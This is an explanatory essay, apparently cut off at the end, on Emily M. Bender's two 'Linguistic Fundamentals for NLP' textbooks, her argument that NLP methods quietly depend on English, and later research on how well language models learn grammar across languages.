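# Emily M. Bender's "Linguistic Fundamentals for NLP" Books and Their Link to Her Critique of AI

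## Language technology and Bender's case for linguistics before 2013

Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote two short textbooks for people who build language technology but never studied linguistics: *Linguistic Fundamentals for Natural Language Processing* (2013) and a second volume with Alex Lascarides (2019). Many readers know her instead as a critic of large language models and of what companies claim for "AI". The first book grew out of an argument she began with engineers in 2009.

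*Natural language processing* (NLP) means building computer systems that take in or produce human language, such as a program that translates Turkish web pages into English. The program's input is *linguistic form*, the observable side of language: sounds, letters, words and their order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words but differ in form because the word order differs.

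Linguists study form and meaning at several levels. *Morphology* is how meaningful parts called morphemes make up words, as "un-", "lock" and "-ed" make up "unlocked". *Syntax* is how words combine into phrases and sentences. English speakers accept "the cat sleeps" but reject "cat the sleeps". *Semantics* is the meaning that words and sentences keep from one use to the next. In "the dog bit the man", the dog is the biter no matter who says it. *Pragmatics* is what people convey by using a sentence in a particular context. A guest who says "it's cold in here" may want the host to shut a window. That wish is the guest's *communicative intent*, which is what a speaker wants to convey to a listener.

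A *language model* is a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text before or around them. After "the cat sat on the", it should give "mat" a higher probability than "of". Around 2010, such models were mostly components of larger systems. For example, a speech recogniser used one to choose the more likely of two word sequences that sound alike.

### Building language technology around 2010

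By then most NLP researchers had stopped writing rules by hand. They collected examples, marked the right answer on each, and used a statistical program to find the regularities. In *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP*, Bender (2011) draws this procedure as a chain in which a program extracts features from annotated data and a learner uses those features to produce a model.

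A *feature* is a property of the input that an engineer chooses for a learning algorithm to use. A program that labels words as nouns or verbs might use the last three letters of each word and the word before it as features, and the algorithm learns from examples how much weight to give each one. For whole documents, the simplest features are word counts. A *bag of words* records how often each word occurs but not the order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are represented identically. Losing the order hardly matters for sorting news stories by topic, but it makes it impossible to determine who bit whom.

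Once the system ran, a careful engineer did *error analysis*, reading through the mistakes to look for a pattern. If the labeller often mislabelled words like "building", which can be a noun or a form of a verb, the engineer could use that pattern to choose a better feature. Choosing features and interpreting errors both draw on knowledge of how language works, and few people in the field had much of it. In a review of *Linguistic Fundamentals for Natural Language Processing*, the machine-learning researcher Chris Dyer (2015) wrote that people trained in the previous 15 to 20 years could have successful careers with only "a haphazard knowledge of the science of natural languages".

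Some researchers considered it a strength that their systems used little linguistic knowledge. In *The #BenderRule*, a 2019 essay for the online magazine The Gradient, Bender recalls the claim that machine learning was cheaper than rule-writing because it needed less input from linguists. The most strident version was that a system with no linguistic knowledge was therefore "language independent" and, given training data in any language, would do as well in that language as in English.

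### Grammars from a questionnaire

Bender came from the tradition of writing grammar rules by hand. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a Stanford doctorate in linguistics (2000), a year as a grammar engineer for Japanese at a company, and posts at the University of Washington from 2003. In a 2024 talk, *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, she also mentions early work as a research assistant on the English Resource Grammar, a very large hand-built grammar of English.

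Grammar engineering means writing the grammar of a language as a computer program. Zamaraeva, Curtis and colleagues (2022) explain it with the sentence "the cat sleeps" in *20 years of the Grammar Matrix*, a retrospective that Bender co-wrote. The grammar's dictionary lists "cat" as a noun and "sleep" as a verb that takes a subject but no object. The form "sleeps" requires a third person singular subject. "The cat" is one, so the program accepts the sentence and assigns it a structure and a formal representation of its meaning. In "the cats sleeps", the plural noun conflicts with this requirement, so the program finds no structure. The engineer runs the grammar on a list of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and investigates every wrong result. The grammar can also start from a meaning representation and generate all the sentences it allows for that meaning, which tends to expose mistakes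 faster.

Such grammars take years to build. Developers started work on the English one in 1994. The Grammar Matrix, a project that Bender has led since its early days in 2001, speeds up the first stage. A linguist fills in a web questionnaire about a language, covering its word order, whether its nouns carry case endings, and how it forms negatives and yes-no questions, and also enters some words and endings. The software checks the answers for contradictions, such as saying that the language has no words like "the" and then listing one. It then combines a core meant for all languages with stored analyses that match the answers to produce a working starter grammar.

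In *Grammar Prototyping and Testing with the LinGO Grammar Matrix Customization System*, Bender, Drellishak and colleagues (2010) report starter grammars for more than 40 languages, built in a graduate course. They give the sizes of eleven that students wrote in three weeks each. The Vietnamese grammar has 2 rules that operate on words and 26 that build phrases, while the grammar of Shona, a Bantu language, has 51 word rules and 9 phrase rules. The exact figures mean little because these are small fragments by beginners, but they reflect a real difference between the languages. Shona expresses within words much of what Vietnamese expresses by combining words. Anyone who works with such grammars every day sees English as one point in a wide range. The same National Science Foundation grant supported the 2010 system and the two papers in which Bender presented this view to machine learning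 researchers.

### What a method can owe to English

*Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent* (Bender 2009) states its thesis in its title, where "!=" is programming notation for "is not equal to". The 2011 paper is an expanded version. Bender concedes to the engineers that a method with no rules about English can be applied to another language, in the sense that the software will run, but whether it will work there is a separate question.

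Her chief example is the n-gram model, a standard kind of language model at the time. It predicts each word from the few words before it, by counting. With a window of three words, the probability of "houses" after "in my" is

count("in my houses") ÷ count("in my").

The formula does not refer to English, but Bender argues that it does well on English partly because English words take few endings and word order is fairly fixed.

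Turkish lacks both properties. "In my houses" is a single word, *evlerimde*, made up of *ev* "house", *-ler* plural, *-im* "my" and *-de* "in". A Turkish noun combines two numbers, seven options for the possessor (six persons, or none) and six cases. That makes 84 combinations, though some share a spelling, while English has little more than "house" and "houses". A training text of a given size therefore contains far fewer examples of each Turkish form, and many ordinary forms do not appear at all. Engineers call this data sparsity. A word-based Turkish model also cannot learn how *-im* and *-de* behave across thousands of different nouns, as an English model can with "my" and "in", because it treats *evlerimde* and *evlerimden* ("from my houses") as two unrelated symbols.

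Word order adds to the problem. In "the girl read the book at home last night", the subject and verb are adjacent. In a neutral Turkish version, *kız dün akşam evde kitabı okudu* (word for word, "girl yesterday evening at-home book read"), four words separate them. To stress that it was the girl who read the book, a speaker can say *kitabı dün akşam evde kız okudu*, which puts the subject next to the verb. Turkish listeners still understand who read what because the ending on *kitabı* marks the book as the thing read. A model with a three-word window captures the link between subject and verb in the second Turkish sentence but not in the first.

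The word-order half of the argument is weaker than the half about endings. The 2011 paper itself cites Sanjeev Khudanpur, a speech researcher, who held that free word order does less harm than one might expect because order within phrases stays fairly stable even when the phrases move. Specialists already knew about the problem with endings and had a remedy in "factored" language models, which represent each word as a bundle of properties and so can count endings as well as whole words. Bender observes that this remedy made the method more general by adding linguistic knowledge.

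A second example is a program for splitting words into morphemes that the NLP researchers Sajib Dasgupta and Vincent Ng published in 2007. They had designed it for many languages and tested it on four, which was well above the norm. It scored 79.4 out of 100 for English, 66.5 for Finnish and 66.2 for Turkish. The program discovers an ending by finding a word both with and without it, as with "-ing" in "walking" and "walk". Turkish and Finnish verbs seldom appear without an ending, so the program often can't make this comparison. Both languages also change the vowels of many endings to match the vowels of the root. The Turkish plural is *-ler* in *evler* "houses" but *-lar* in *okullar* "schools", and Bender suspects that the program mistook such variants for different endings. She calls this speculation, and nobody had run the experiment that would settle it. She also accepts that some tasks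 are harder in some languages. Turning letters into sounds, for example, is harder in English than in German, Dutch or French because English spelling is so irregular. But she demands that developers look for a hidden assumption before they blame the language.

Bender calls the general fault *overfitting*, a machine learning term that normally means a model has learned the quirks of its training examples. She applies it to researchers who fit their methods to a familiar language, such as English. They choose features using their intuitions about that language and keep whatever raises the score on a test set in it. After some years, their tools are shaped by the language even though no one explicitly coded any rules of its grammar.

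### Counting the languages

If a program's design can't show whether it is language-independent, someone has to test it. Bender looked for such tests in the papers from the 2008 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, and the 2009 meeting of its European chapter (EACL).

| | ACL 2008 | EACL 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers surveyed | 119 | 98 |
| Papers on exactly one language or language pair | 95 (80%) | 74 (76%) |
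| English, share of single-language studies | 63% | 55% |
| Indo-European languages, share of single-language studies | 85% | 91% |
| Language families studied, out of 94 | 7 | 8 |

The EACL percentages leave out two papers that drew on hundreds of languages. Sixteen of the ACL papers explicitly claimed that their methods would carry over to other languages, and seven of those had tried them on more than one language. Only two of the 217 papers tested a system on languages not used to develop it, which is the evaluation Bender considers ideal. Of the 45 EACL papers that dealt only with English, 33 never stated the language directly, so readers had to infer it from the examples or data sets.

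These counts cover two conferences within a year of each other, so they cannot establish a trend, as one of the paper's reviewers pointed out. The percentages also depend on what is counted. According to the essay in The Gradient, the researcher Sabrina Mielke later put English at 87% for the same ACL meeting by counting papers rather than studies of a language, as Bender had. By either count, the field had very little evidence on whether its methods were language independent, because researchers had hardly tested this. The counts do not measure how badly those methods would have done on other languages.

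Bender's remedy is linguistic typology, the branch of linguistics that compares languages and maps how they vary. Using it takes little extra work because typologists have already done the research. The *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a free online database, had 142 chapters at the time, which are most useful to an engineer as a list of assumptions to check. In the chapter on negation, every language in the sample has a dedicated negative morpheme, which may be a separate word, an ending, or a pair of markers on either side of the verb. A program that scans medical notes for a word like "not" will miss the other kinds. Bender counts a system as language independent, in her practical sense, if it first works out what type of language it has been given and then adjusts its settings. She does not require one procedure that fits all languages, but she excludes systems that have separate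 settings for each known language.

The 2011 paper goes further and argues that language independence cannot be achieved without linguistic knowledge. Its examples don't support so strong a claim. They show that a method may depend on English without anyone noticing, but not that typology is the only way to discover or fix the problem. More varied test data might achieve much of the same. There was also little evidence that typology helped in practice. Bender's best example of a learning program with built-in typological facts, from 2001, had only been run on English, as she acknowledges in a footnote.

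Bender ends the paper with a list of dos and don'ts. She advises authors to name the language they study even when it is English, advice that colleagues turned into the "Bender Rule" in 2019. She also advises them to talk to linguists. She expects people in NLP to take some linguistics coursework, though not necessarily a second degree. She partly blames her own discipline, because a computer scientist who sat through a course in mainstream theoretical linguistics could easily conclude that the subject was of no help.

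In June 2012, Bender taught a three-and-a-half-hour tutorial, *100 Things You Always Wanted to Know about Linguistics But Were Afraid to Ask* (Bender, 2012), at the North American chapter's conference in Montréal. Its abstract starts from a task familiar to engineers, extracting "who did what to whom" from a sentence. Languages mark these relations in different ways, and an engineer who knows those ways can choose better features and make more sense of errors. Bender planned to ask the participants what tasks and data they worked on and to apply each linguistic property to those. The outline runs from morphology through basic syntax to complications such as dropped subjects, and then to software and databases. On 26 June 2013, the series editor Graeme Hirst announced the finished book, and the abstract in Hirst (2013), *New Book*, opens with the same sentences as the tutorial's.

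## The 2013 book on morphology and syntax

*Linguistic Fundamentals for Natural Language Processing* consists of short entries numbered 0 to 100, which Bender calls vignettes. Each entry's heading is a one-sentence claim, so the table of contents also outlines the argument. In a 2020 article for the website KDnuggets, Bender explains that she used the short format and examples from many languages to make complex ideas approachable.

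Bender sets out the book's thesis in Vignettes 0 to 6. She starts, as in the 2012 tutorial, from the use of linguistic knowledge in feature design and error analysis. The world has about 7,000 living languages, which differ within limits and often resemble each other because they share an ancestor, a region or a structural type. In Vignette 6, she concludes that information about this variation "can" make systems more portable across languages. This is weaker than the claim in her 2011 paper that language independence is impossible without linguistic knowledge.

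### More than a bag of words

The headline of vignette 1 is "Morphosyntax is the difference between a sentence and a bag of words". Morphosyntax covers morphology and syntax, which constrain how words combine and what the combination means.

Suppose one medical note reads "the patient who did not take the drug recovered" and another reads "the patient who took the drug did not recover". A program that reduces every verb to its basic form before counting words will get the same counts for both notes, even though the first patient got well without the drug and the second took it and stayed ill. The notes differ in which verb "not" applies to, and word counts don't record that.

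Grammatical rules also help a reader choose between meanings, as vignette 46 explains. English speakers reject "the boys sings" because the verb must agree with its subject. By the same rule, the singer in "the teacher of the boys who sings" must be the teacher, because "the boys" would require "sing".

The chapters on morphology explain that a morpheme can be spread through a word or have no visible form. Arabic *kitāb* "book" and *kātib* "writer" share the root *k-t-b*, whose consonants are separated by vowels, so a program that cuts words into consecutive pieces cannot isolate it. In "the sheep sleep", the plural of "sheep" has no visible form, and only the verb shows that there is more than one.

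Languages also differ in what they express within words. A Turkish speaker who saw Ahmet arrive can say *Ahmet geldi*, "Ahmet came". One who only heard about it or worked it out says *Ahmet gelmiş*. Linguists call this marking of the source of information *evidentiality*. English speakers can add a word like "apparently", but Turkish marks the distinction in the verb's ending, so a program that strips Turkish verbs down to their roots will lose it.

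### Who did what to whom

English speakers rely mainly on word order to identify the subject and object. German speakers can also use case, a marking on the noun phrase that shows its role. *Der Hund biss den Mann* and *Den Mann biss der Hund* both mean "the dog bit the man", because *der* marks the dog as subject and *den* marks the man as object.

Swahili marks subject and object through agreement on the verb. In *mtoto alikisoma kitabu*, "the child read the book", the verb breaks down as *a-li-ki-soma*, "she/he-past-it-read". The prefix *a-* matches the noun class of *mtoto* "child", and *ki-* matches that of *kitabu* "book", so the prefixes show who read what even if *kitabu* comes first. When both nouns belong to the same class, as "child" and "teacher" do, the prefixes can't tell them apart, and word order has to distinguish subject from object.

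German puts the information on the noun phrases, while Swahili puts it on the verb. The verb is the *head* of the clause, the word that determines what else the clause can contain. According to vignette 81, marking on the head is more common across languages. An engineer who knows only European case systems may look for the information in the wrong place.

A program must also distinguish *arguments*, the phrases that fill roles the verb provides, from *adjuncts*, which add information such as a time or a place. In "Kim put the book on the shelf on Tuesday", "on the shelf" is an argument and "on Tuesday" is an adjunct, although both start with "on".

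One test for whether a phrase is an argument of a verb is whether the sentence is incomplete without it. "Kim put the book" is incomplete, so "on the shelf" is an argument of "put" in "Kim put the book on the shelf". Some arguments are optional, though. "The cake" is an argument of "ate" in "Kim ate the cake", even though "Kim ate" is a complete sentence.

Another test uses entailment, meaning what must be true if a sentence is true. "Kim slept in the garden" entails that Kim did something in the garden, so "in the garden" is an adjunct. "Kim relied on Sandy" does not entail that Kim did something "on Sandy". The phrase "on Sandy" gets its role from "relied", which makes it an argument.

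Several adjuncts can also modify the same verb, as in "Kim slept in the garden on Tuesday for an hour". Each adjunct depends on "slept" grammatically, but the dependence is reversed in the meaning. "In" expresses a relation between the sleeping and the garden, so the sleeping is an argument of "in". The same analysis applies to words other than verbs, such as the adjective "fond", which needs an argument, as in "fond of Sandy".

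### When grammar and meaning part ways

Bender writes in the headline of vignette 74 that semantic dependencies matter more than surface ones for many applications. Chapter 9 covers constructions in which the two differ. The table below lists the name of each action or state, followed by its participants in parentheses.

| Construction | Example | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | "The book was read by Kim" | read(Kim, book) |
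| Dative shift | "Kim gave Sandy the book" / "Kim gave the book to Sandy" | give(Kim, book, Sandy) |
| Subject without a role | "It rained" | rain() |
| Coordination | "Kim bought and read the book" | buy(Kim, book); read(Kim, book) |
| Long-distance dependency | "Which book did Kim say Sandy read?" | say(Kim, read(Sandy, which book)) |

A harder case is a pair of sentences that look alike:

- "Kim seems to sleep": seem(sleep(Kim))
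- "Kim tries to sleep": try(Kim, sleep(Kim))

Linguists call "seem" a *raising* verb and "try" a *control* verb. Kim is the grammatical subject of both, but "seem" has only one semantic role, which the whole situation of Kim sleeping fills. "Try" has two roles, one for the person who tries and one for what that person attempts. Kim fills the first and is also the sleeper in the attempted situation.

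Replacing the subject with "it" shows the difference. "It seems to be raining" is fine because "seem" needs no participant as its subject, but "It tries to rain" is odd because trying requires someone who tries. The passive also shows the difference. "The doctor seems to have examined Kim" and "Kim seems to have been examined by the doctor" describe the same situation, but "The doctor tried to examine Kim" and "Kim tried to be examined by the doctor" do not, because the person trying changes from the doctor to Kim. A program that treats every grammatical subject as the doer will get "seem" wrong, and it may miss who is sleeping in both original sentences because "sleep" has no subject of its own.

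Japanese can create a similar mismatch with a single morpheme. *Hanako-ga hon-o yonda* means "Hanako read the book", with *-ga* on the subject and *-o* on the object. The causative adds a person:

*Taroo-ga Hanako-ni hon-o yom-ase-ta*
Taro-subject Hanako-to book-object read-make-past
"Taro made Hanako read the book": cause(Taro, read(Hanako, book))

Taro now has the subject marker, but Hanako is still the reader. Her name has *-ni*, which also marks the recipient in *Taroo-ga Hanako-ni hon-o ageta*, "Taro gave Hanako the book". Both sentences have the same noun phrases, with the same endings and order, so only the verb shows whether Hanako reads or receives the book. A program has to detect *-ase-* inside the verb to find the causative.

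Sometimes a sentence leaves out a participant. "Kim ate" means Kim ate something or other, while "Kim noticed" only makes sense if the listener can tell what Kim noticed. In Japanese, *tabeta* "ate" can be a full sentence, and listeners work out both the eater and the food from context.

In the book's headlines, Bender says that there is no universal set of parts of speech, and that even for a single language there is no agreed set of semantic roles. This makes portability harder than the book's thesis may at first suggest, since the same label may not mean exactly the same thing in two languages. In the final chapter, she points engineers to programs that split words into morphemes, parsers that recover semantic dependencies, and databases of how languages vary.

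### Reviews and the Bender Rule

Francis Tyers reviewed the book in the journal *Machine Translation* in 2014, and Dyer reviewed it in *Computational Linguistics* in 2015. Dyer thinks the book's greatest strength is the range of phenomena it covers, and he credits this range to Bender staying close to the data. He thinks the chapter on arguments and adjuncts is perhaps the best, and he finds it useful that Bender connects these concepts to existing lexical databases.

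His main complaint is that Bender sometimes assumes a theoretical position without telling readers about alternatives. For example, the book explains grammaticality almost entirely through parts of speech, which look quite different in many theories of syntax. Dyer also gives a practical reason to discuss theory. Some linguists describe sound changes within words through rules that rewrite one form as another, others through competing constraints, and each approach suggests a different kind of program. He would also have liked some basic logical notation in the chapter on arguments. That seems right, because a line such as try(Kim, sleep(Kim)) shows a distinction that takes a paragraph to explain. Still, Dyer calls the objection slight and recommends the book.

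Outside the classroom, Bender's argument about language coverage spread mainly through the Bender Rule, that researchers should name the language they study. In 2011, Bender argued that leaving English unnamed gives work a "false veneer of language-independence". In the Gradient essay, Bender recalls repeating the complaint on Twitter in November 2018, after reading papers that presented English data sets without clearly identifying them as English.

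*Do we Name the Languages we Study?* measures how often papers follow the rule of naming the language they study. It covers nearly 14,000 papers from the conferences LREC (2000 to 2020), which focuses on language resources, and ACL (1979 to 2020). The researchers labelled nearly 1,000 papers by hand and trained two classifiers to label the rest. Between 80 and 90% of the LREC papers followed the rule, and ACL papers did so less often. Most of those papers appeared before the rule had a name, so the high LREC figure doesn't measure Bender's influence. People who publish data sets have an obvious reason to say which language is in them. A paper can also follow the rule while testing only English.

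### Grammar learned from text

The advice on feature design became outdated fastest, because engineers now mostly train neural networks, which build their own internal features from raw text. Researchers test how much grammar a language model has learned with *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ in one respect so that only one is grammatical. The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

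The best-known English collection, BLiMP, dates from 2020. *RuBLiMP* (2024), which introduces a Russian counterpart, reports that BLiMP contains 67 kinds of contrast with 1,000 pairs each, grouped into 12 phenomena. These include agreement, argument structure, raising and control, and long-distance dependencies, all of which Bender's book covers. Bender offered these topics as a guide to designing features, but researchers now use them to test models built without such features.

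*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test across languages, with more than 128,000 sentence pairs in 101 languages. All the pairs test agreement between a subject and a verb or participle. The software takes sentences that linguists have annotated for grammatical structure, finds the subject and verb, and swaps one form for another, turning "the boys walk" into "the boys walks". The annotated sentences and the dictionary that supplies the word forms both use a universal set of grammatical features. Bender was right that such categories fit imperfectly, but this rough common scheme was good enough to build a test.

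The swap does not always create an error. Turkish speakers can say either *oğlanlar yürüyorlar* or *oğlanlar yürüyor* for "the boys are walking", with a plural or a singular verb. A test copied from English would mark a model down for preferring the singular, which is more common. To avoid this, Jumelet and colleagues counted how often subjects and verbs match in annotated text. When a plural subject comes before the verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% in Turkish. They decided against typological databases, the resource Bender recommends, because those record whether agreement is possible, while the test depends on whether it is compulsory.

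This example supports the part of Bender's thesis about error analysis. Without knowing how Turkish agreement works, a researcher could mistake a fault in the test for a fault in the model. But that knowledge came from linguists' annotations and from counting, which a typological database could not have replaced.

Across 42 models, scores were higher for larger models and for languages with more training text. The models acquired this ability during their initial training on text, and the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant could weaken it. Even small models can do very well. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes MultiBLiMP as fairly simple and cites an average of 95.8% on European languages for Goldfish, a family of single-language models with only 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) each.

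*BLiMPPI* (2026) tests a part of grammar other than agreement, the use of words like "ever", which fits in "Kim has not ever slept" but not in "Kim has ever slept". The table gives accuracy on such words, then accuracy on agreement in MultiBLiMP, for five of the 28 languages that both benchmarks cover.

| Language | *BLiMPPI* pairs | Goldfish, one language | OLMo, 32 billion parameters | Llama, 70 billion parameters |
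|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 47 | 91.5 / 98.4 | 55.3 / 79.7 | 85.1 / 91.0 |
| Armenian | 42 | 95.2 / 98.4 | 45.2 / 86.9 | 92.9 / 98.4 |
| Greek | 87 | 93.1 / 98.8 | 69.0 / 96.9 | 92.0 / 99.3 |
| Slovak | 294 | 96.3 / 95.2 | 50.3 / 77.2 | 84.4 / 91.8 |
| Urdu | 60 | 95.0 / 96.4 | 83.3 / 96.5 | 98.3 / 97.5 |

In Icelandic, Armenian and Slovak, OLMo scores close to chance on "ever"-type words but much higher on agreement. The tiny Goldfish models beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama on these words in four of the five languages. Most rows have 42 to 87 pairs, so a gap of a few points means little, but OLMo's drop is too large to dismiss as noise. A good agreement score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the rest of a language's grammar.

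Some constructions have been much harder for models. *Copy First, Translate Later* leaves out Japanese sentences with long-range dependencies because models in a 2023 evaluation scored as low as 17% on them, far below chance. That figure is too old to describe current models, but it shows how much an average score depends on which phenomena researchers include.

### Is Turkish harder for a language model?

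Bender's 2009 warning about Turkish concerned models that treat every word as a single symbol. Modern models first use a *tokeniser* to split text into frequent pieces, so *evlerimde* "in my houses" and *evlerimden* "from my houses" can have most of their pieces in common. The pieces need not be morphemes. For example, a tokeniser might split "books" into "boo" and "ks".

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) still found a performance gap between agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which tend to use a separate morpheme for each piece of grammatical information, and fusional ones such as Spanish. In Spanish *hablo* "I speak", the ending *-o* marks person, number and tense at once. They examined 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages, with training sets of matching size from 1 million to 1 billion tokens.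 Morphological type helped to predict how well a model handled new text, even after they accounted for model size, amount of data and language family. Larger multilingual models also did better on fusional languages.

Arnett and Bergen then tested three explanations:

- **Badly placed cuts.** Tokenisers might split agglutinative words in places that hide their morphemes. The researchers checked tokenisers for 22 languages against known morpheme boundaries and found no evidence that this explained the gap.
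- **Inefficient tokenisation.** Longer words and rarer forms might require more pieces for the same text. They found some evidence for this.
- **Too little data.** Computers store text in bytes, and some languages need more bytes than others to convey the same content, partly because of their writing systems. Equal-sized files can therefore contain unequal amounts of information. The gap shrank most when the researchers corrected for this and gave each language type an equivalent amount of text.

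They conclude that a language's morphological type does not make it harder for a model to learn. If they are right, Bender's warning about Turkish was correct for the models of 2009 but does not identify a lasting obstacle. The result also counts against the idea that engineers must build knowledge of morphemes into a system to make it work across languages, since supplying more text may help more.

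However, all 11 fusional languages in the tokeniser comparison are Indo-European, which makes it hard to separate the effect of morphology from that of a shared family history. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) examines this kind of problem and thanks Arnett for making the analysis scripts available. Even if Arnett and Bergen are right, their remedy requires enough text, which most of the world's 7,000 languages do not have. Bender's demand that developers test each language before claiming success in it still applies. These experiments did not test whether typological knowledge can make up for missing text.

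## The 2019 book on semantics and pragmatics

The second book is about the meanings that languages encode and how people use them to communicate. Bender says in the KDnuggets article that "structure is only part of the equation", because a program can identify the subject and object of every verb and still miss what the speaker means. Bender's co-author, Alex Lascarides, works on semantics at the University of Edinburgh and, with Nicholas Asher, developed a formal theory of how the sentences of a text or conversation relate to each other.

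*Linguistic Fundamentals for Natural Language Processing II* came out in 2019 with a 2020 copyright date and again consists of vignettes numbered 0 to 100. According to its description, NLP will not get beyond "partial, task-specific solutions" unless researchers know how people express and understand communicative intents.

In July 2018, Bender taught from a draft of the book at the ACL meeting in Melbourne, in a tutorial called *100 Things You Always Wanted to Know about Semantics & Pragmatics*. The slides illustrate most of the book's topics with short examples, though the numbering differs from the printed book's.

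According to the tutorial's abstract, NLP aims to build systems that understand people and "mean what they say to you". In the book's description, the systems understand what people mean and produce text that conveys "the intended content". The later wording no longer attributes meaning to the system, and it leaves open whose intention the content reflects. The change may be only stylistic, but the later wording is closer to Bender's later view that language models have no communicative intent.

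### Three levels of meaning

In vignette 4, Bender and Lascarides distinguish the meaning of a form from its meaning in use. In her slides, Bender splits this distinction into three levels, with the example of A asking "Is it raining?" and B answering "Yes."

The first level is what a form means every time it is used. For example, "Is it raining?" is always a question about rain, and "yes" is always a positive answer to some question, which need not be about the weather.

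The second level is what a speaker publicly commits to by using a form in a particular context. B's "yes" answers a question about rain, so B is committed to the claim that it is raining. If A sees that it is dry outside and accuses B of lying, "I didn't say it's raining" is not a valid defense, even though B never spoke the words "it's raining".

The third level is what a hearer infers about the speaker's private thoughts. If A says, "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella", B can fairly reply, "I didn't say that." A may have guessed B's opinion correctly, but B has not publicly committed to it.

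A commitment is different from a belief, which is why lying is possible. Vignette 92 similarly distinguishes working out what someone said from judging whether it is true.

In September 2019 Bender gave a talk at Google, *How do we get to general purpose NLU?* (natural language understanding). She defined communicative intent as what speakers publicly commit to by uttering a form, plus further inferences that they could plausibly deny. Her example was a sentence in Malayalam, a language of southern India, that means "One language is never enough". The form's meaning stays the same, but the intent differs depending on whether a tourist in a market says it about human languages or a programmer maintaining old software says it about programming languages.

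This definition differs slightly from the everyday one, in which intent is whatever the speaker wants to get across. Someone who mishears A's question and says "yes" has to take the answer back, even though they never meant to report rain. Public commitments are useful to engineers because a system can often infer them from the conversation without access to anyone's thoughts.

### Speech acts and Bill's safe

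People also do things by speaking. Vignette 5 covers three kinds of act that the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle distinguished. Bender illustrates them with "Smoking is bad for your health". Saying this meaningful sentence is the *locutionary* act. By saying it, the speaker performs *illocutionary* acts, directly asserting a fact and perhaps indirectly warning the listener not to smoke. If the listener then decides to quit, the speaker has also performed a *perlocutionary* act, one that changes someone's state of mind.

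The form of an utterance often doesn't determine which speech act the speaker is performing. "Have you emptied the dishwasher?" may be a question or a request. Other speech acts are relations between utterances, since an answer requires a question and an explanation requires something to explain (vignette 7).

These relations help to settle what individual words refer to. Vignette 3 states that understanding language requires commonsense reasoning, and the tutorial's example comes from a 1979 paper by the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs. It starts with "John can open Bill's safe" and continues in one of two ways:

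- "He knows the combination."
- "He should change the combination."

Most readers take "he" to be John in the first continuation and Bill in the second. Grammar allows "he" to refer to either man, so readers rely on what they know about safes. Knowing the combination lets a person open a safe, so the first continuation makes sense as an explanation of why John can open it. A new combination would keep John out, so the second makes sense as something Bill, the owner, should do because John can open the safe.

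So a program needs both facts about safes and an assumption that the two sentences belong together. More generally, according to Vignette 14, a program that has resolved the ambiguities in a form gets an abstract representation of meaning, and coherence and the speakers' states of mind make the content more specific.

### Logical forms

Dyer had wanted some logical notation in the first book, and the second uses it heavily. A *logical form* is a formula that represents what a sentence says about the world. Bender gives one for a sentence about a meeting. A slightly shorter version of her example, "Kim met Sandy at dusk in the garden with a lantern", has this logical form:

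meet(e, x, y) ∧ Kim(x) ∧ Sandy(y) ∧ at(e, d) ∧ dusk(d) ∧ in(e, g) ∧ garden(g) ∧ with(e, l) ∧ lantern(l)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and each letter in parentheses stands for a thing or an event. The letter *e* stands for the meeting, so in(e, g) means that the meeting is in *g*, garden(g) means that *g* is a garden, and at(e, d) gives the meeting's time. Words like "in" take the event as an argument, as in the first book's analysis of adjuncts.

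A formula whose parts are joined by "and" is true only if every part is true, so a program can delete parts of a true formula and the result will still be true. Logicians call this wedge elimination. The sentence has three modifiers (the time, the place and the lantern), and dropping one or more of them gives seven shorter sentences that the original entails, the shortest being "Kim met Sandy".

The shortcut fails under negation. "Kim didn't meet Sandy in the garden" does not entail "Kim didn't meet Sandy", because they may have met elsewhere. A program has to identify which part of the sentence "not" applies to, which linguists call its *scope*.

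Words like "every" and "some" have scope too. "Every student read some book" has two readings, where ∀x means "for every x", ∃y means "there is a y" and the arrow means "if … then":

- ∀x(student(x) → ∃y(book(y) ∧ read(x, y))): each student read a book, possibly a different one.
- ∃y(book(y) ∧ ∀x(student(x) → read(x, y))): there is one book that all the students read.

According to vignette 53, resolving the syntax does not fully resolve this kind of ambiguity. Syntax does fix the order of other operators (vignette 54). In "Every student probably didn't read some book", "probably" must take scope over "not", so the sentence can't mean that it is improbable that the student read one.

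According to vignette 55, the importance of scope depends on the application. A translation program can often ignore the relative scope of "every" and "some", but a hotel search cannot. A customer who asks for all hotels with at least one five-star review wants each hotel to have its own review. If the scopes were reversed, the program would look for a single review that covers all the hotels.

Two sentences that describe the same situation can differ in what a speaker can say next. A speaker can follow "Exactly one of the ten balls is not in the bag" with "It's under the sofa", but that continuation sounds wrong after "Exactly nine of the ten balls are in the bag". In both cases one ball is outside the bag, but only the first sentence introduces that ball in a way that lets "it" refer to it. A program that stores only the facts will miss this difference. Vignette 74 concludes that finding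 what a pronoun refers to depends on logical form.

### What speakers presuppose and imply

"Kim's cousin took an aspirin" entails that someone took an aspirin. It also *presupposes* that Kim has a cousin, meaning the speaker takes this for granted. Vignette 77 distinguishes entailment from presupposition, and negation is a way to test for the difference. "It's not the case that Kim's cousin took an aspirin" doesn't entail that anyone took one, but it still suggests that Kim has a cousin.

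The test needs care because some contexts block a presupposition (vignette 79). "If Sara lives in Paris, her husband is bald" suggests that Sara has a husband. "If Sara is married, her husband is bald" does not, because the first half raises the possibility that she has none. Presuppositions matter in practice. A program that treats everything after a negation as false would read the medical note "the patient doesn't know that the tumour has spread" and miss that the tumour has spread.

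An *implicature* is something a speaker implies beyond what the words express. Suppose someone asks a teacher whether the students passed an exam, and the teacher says, "Some of them did." Listeners usually conclude that not all of them passed. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by assuming that speakers cooperate and give as much information as the conversation requires. A cooperative teacher who knew that all the students had passed would have said so.

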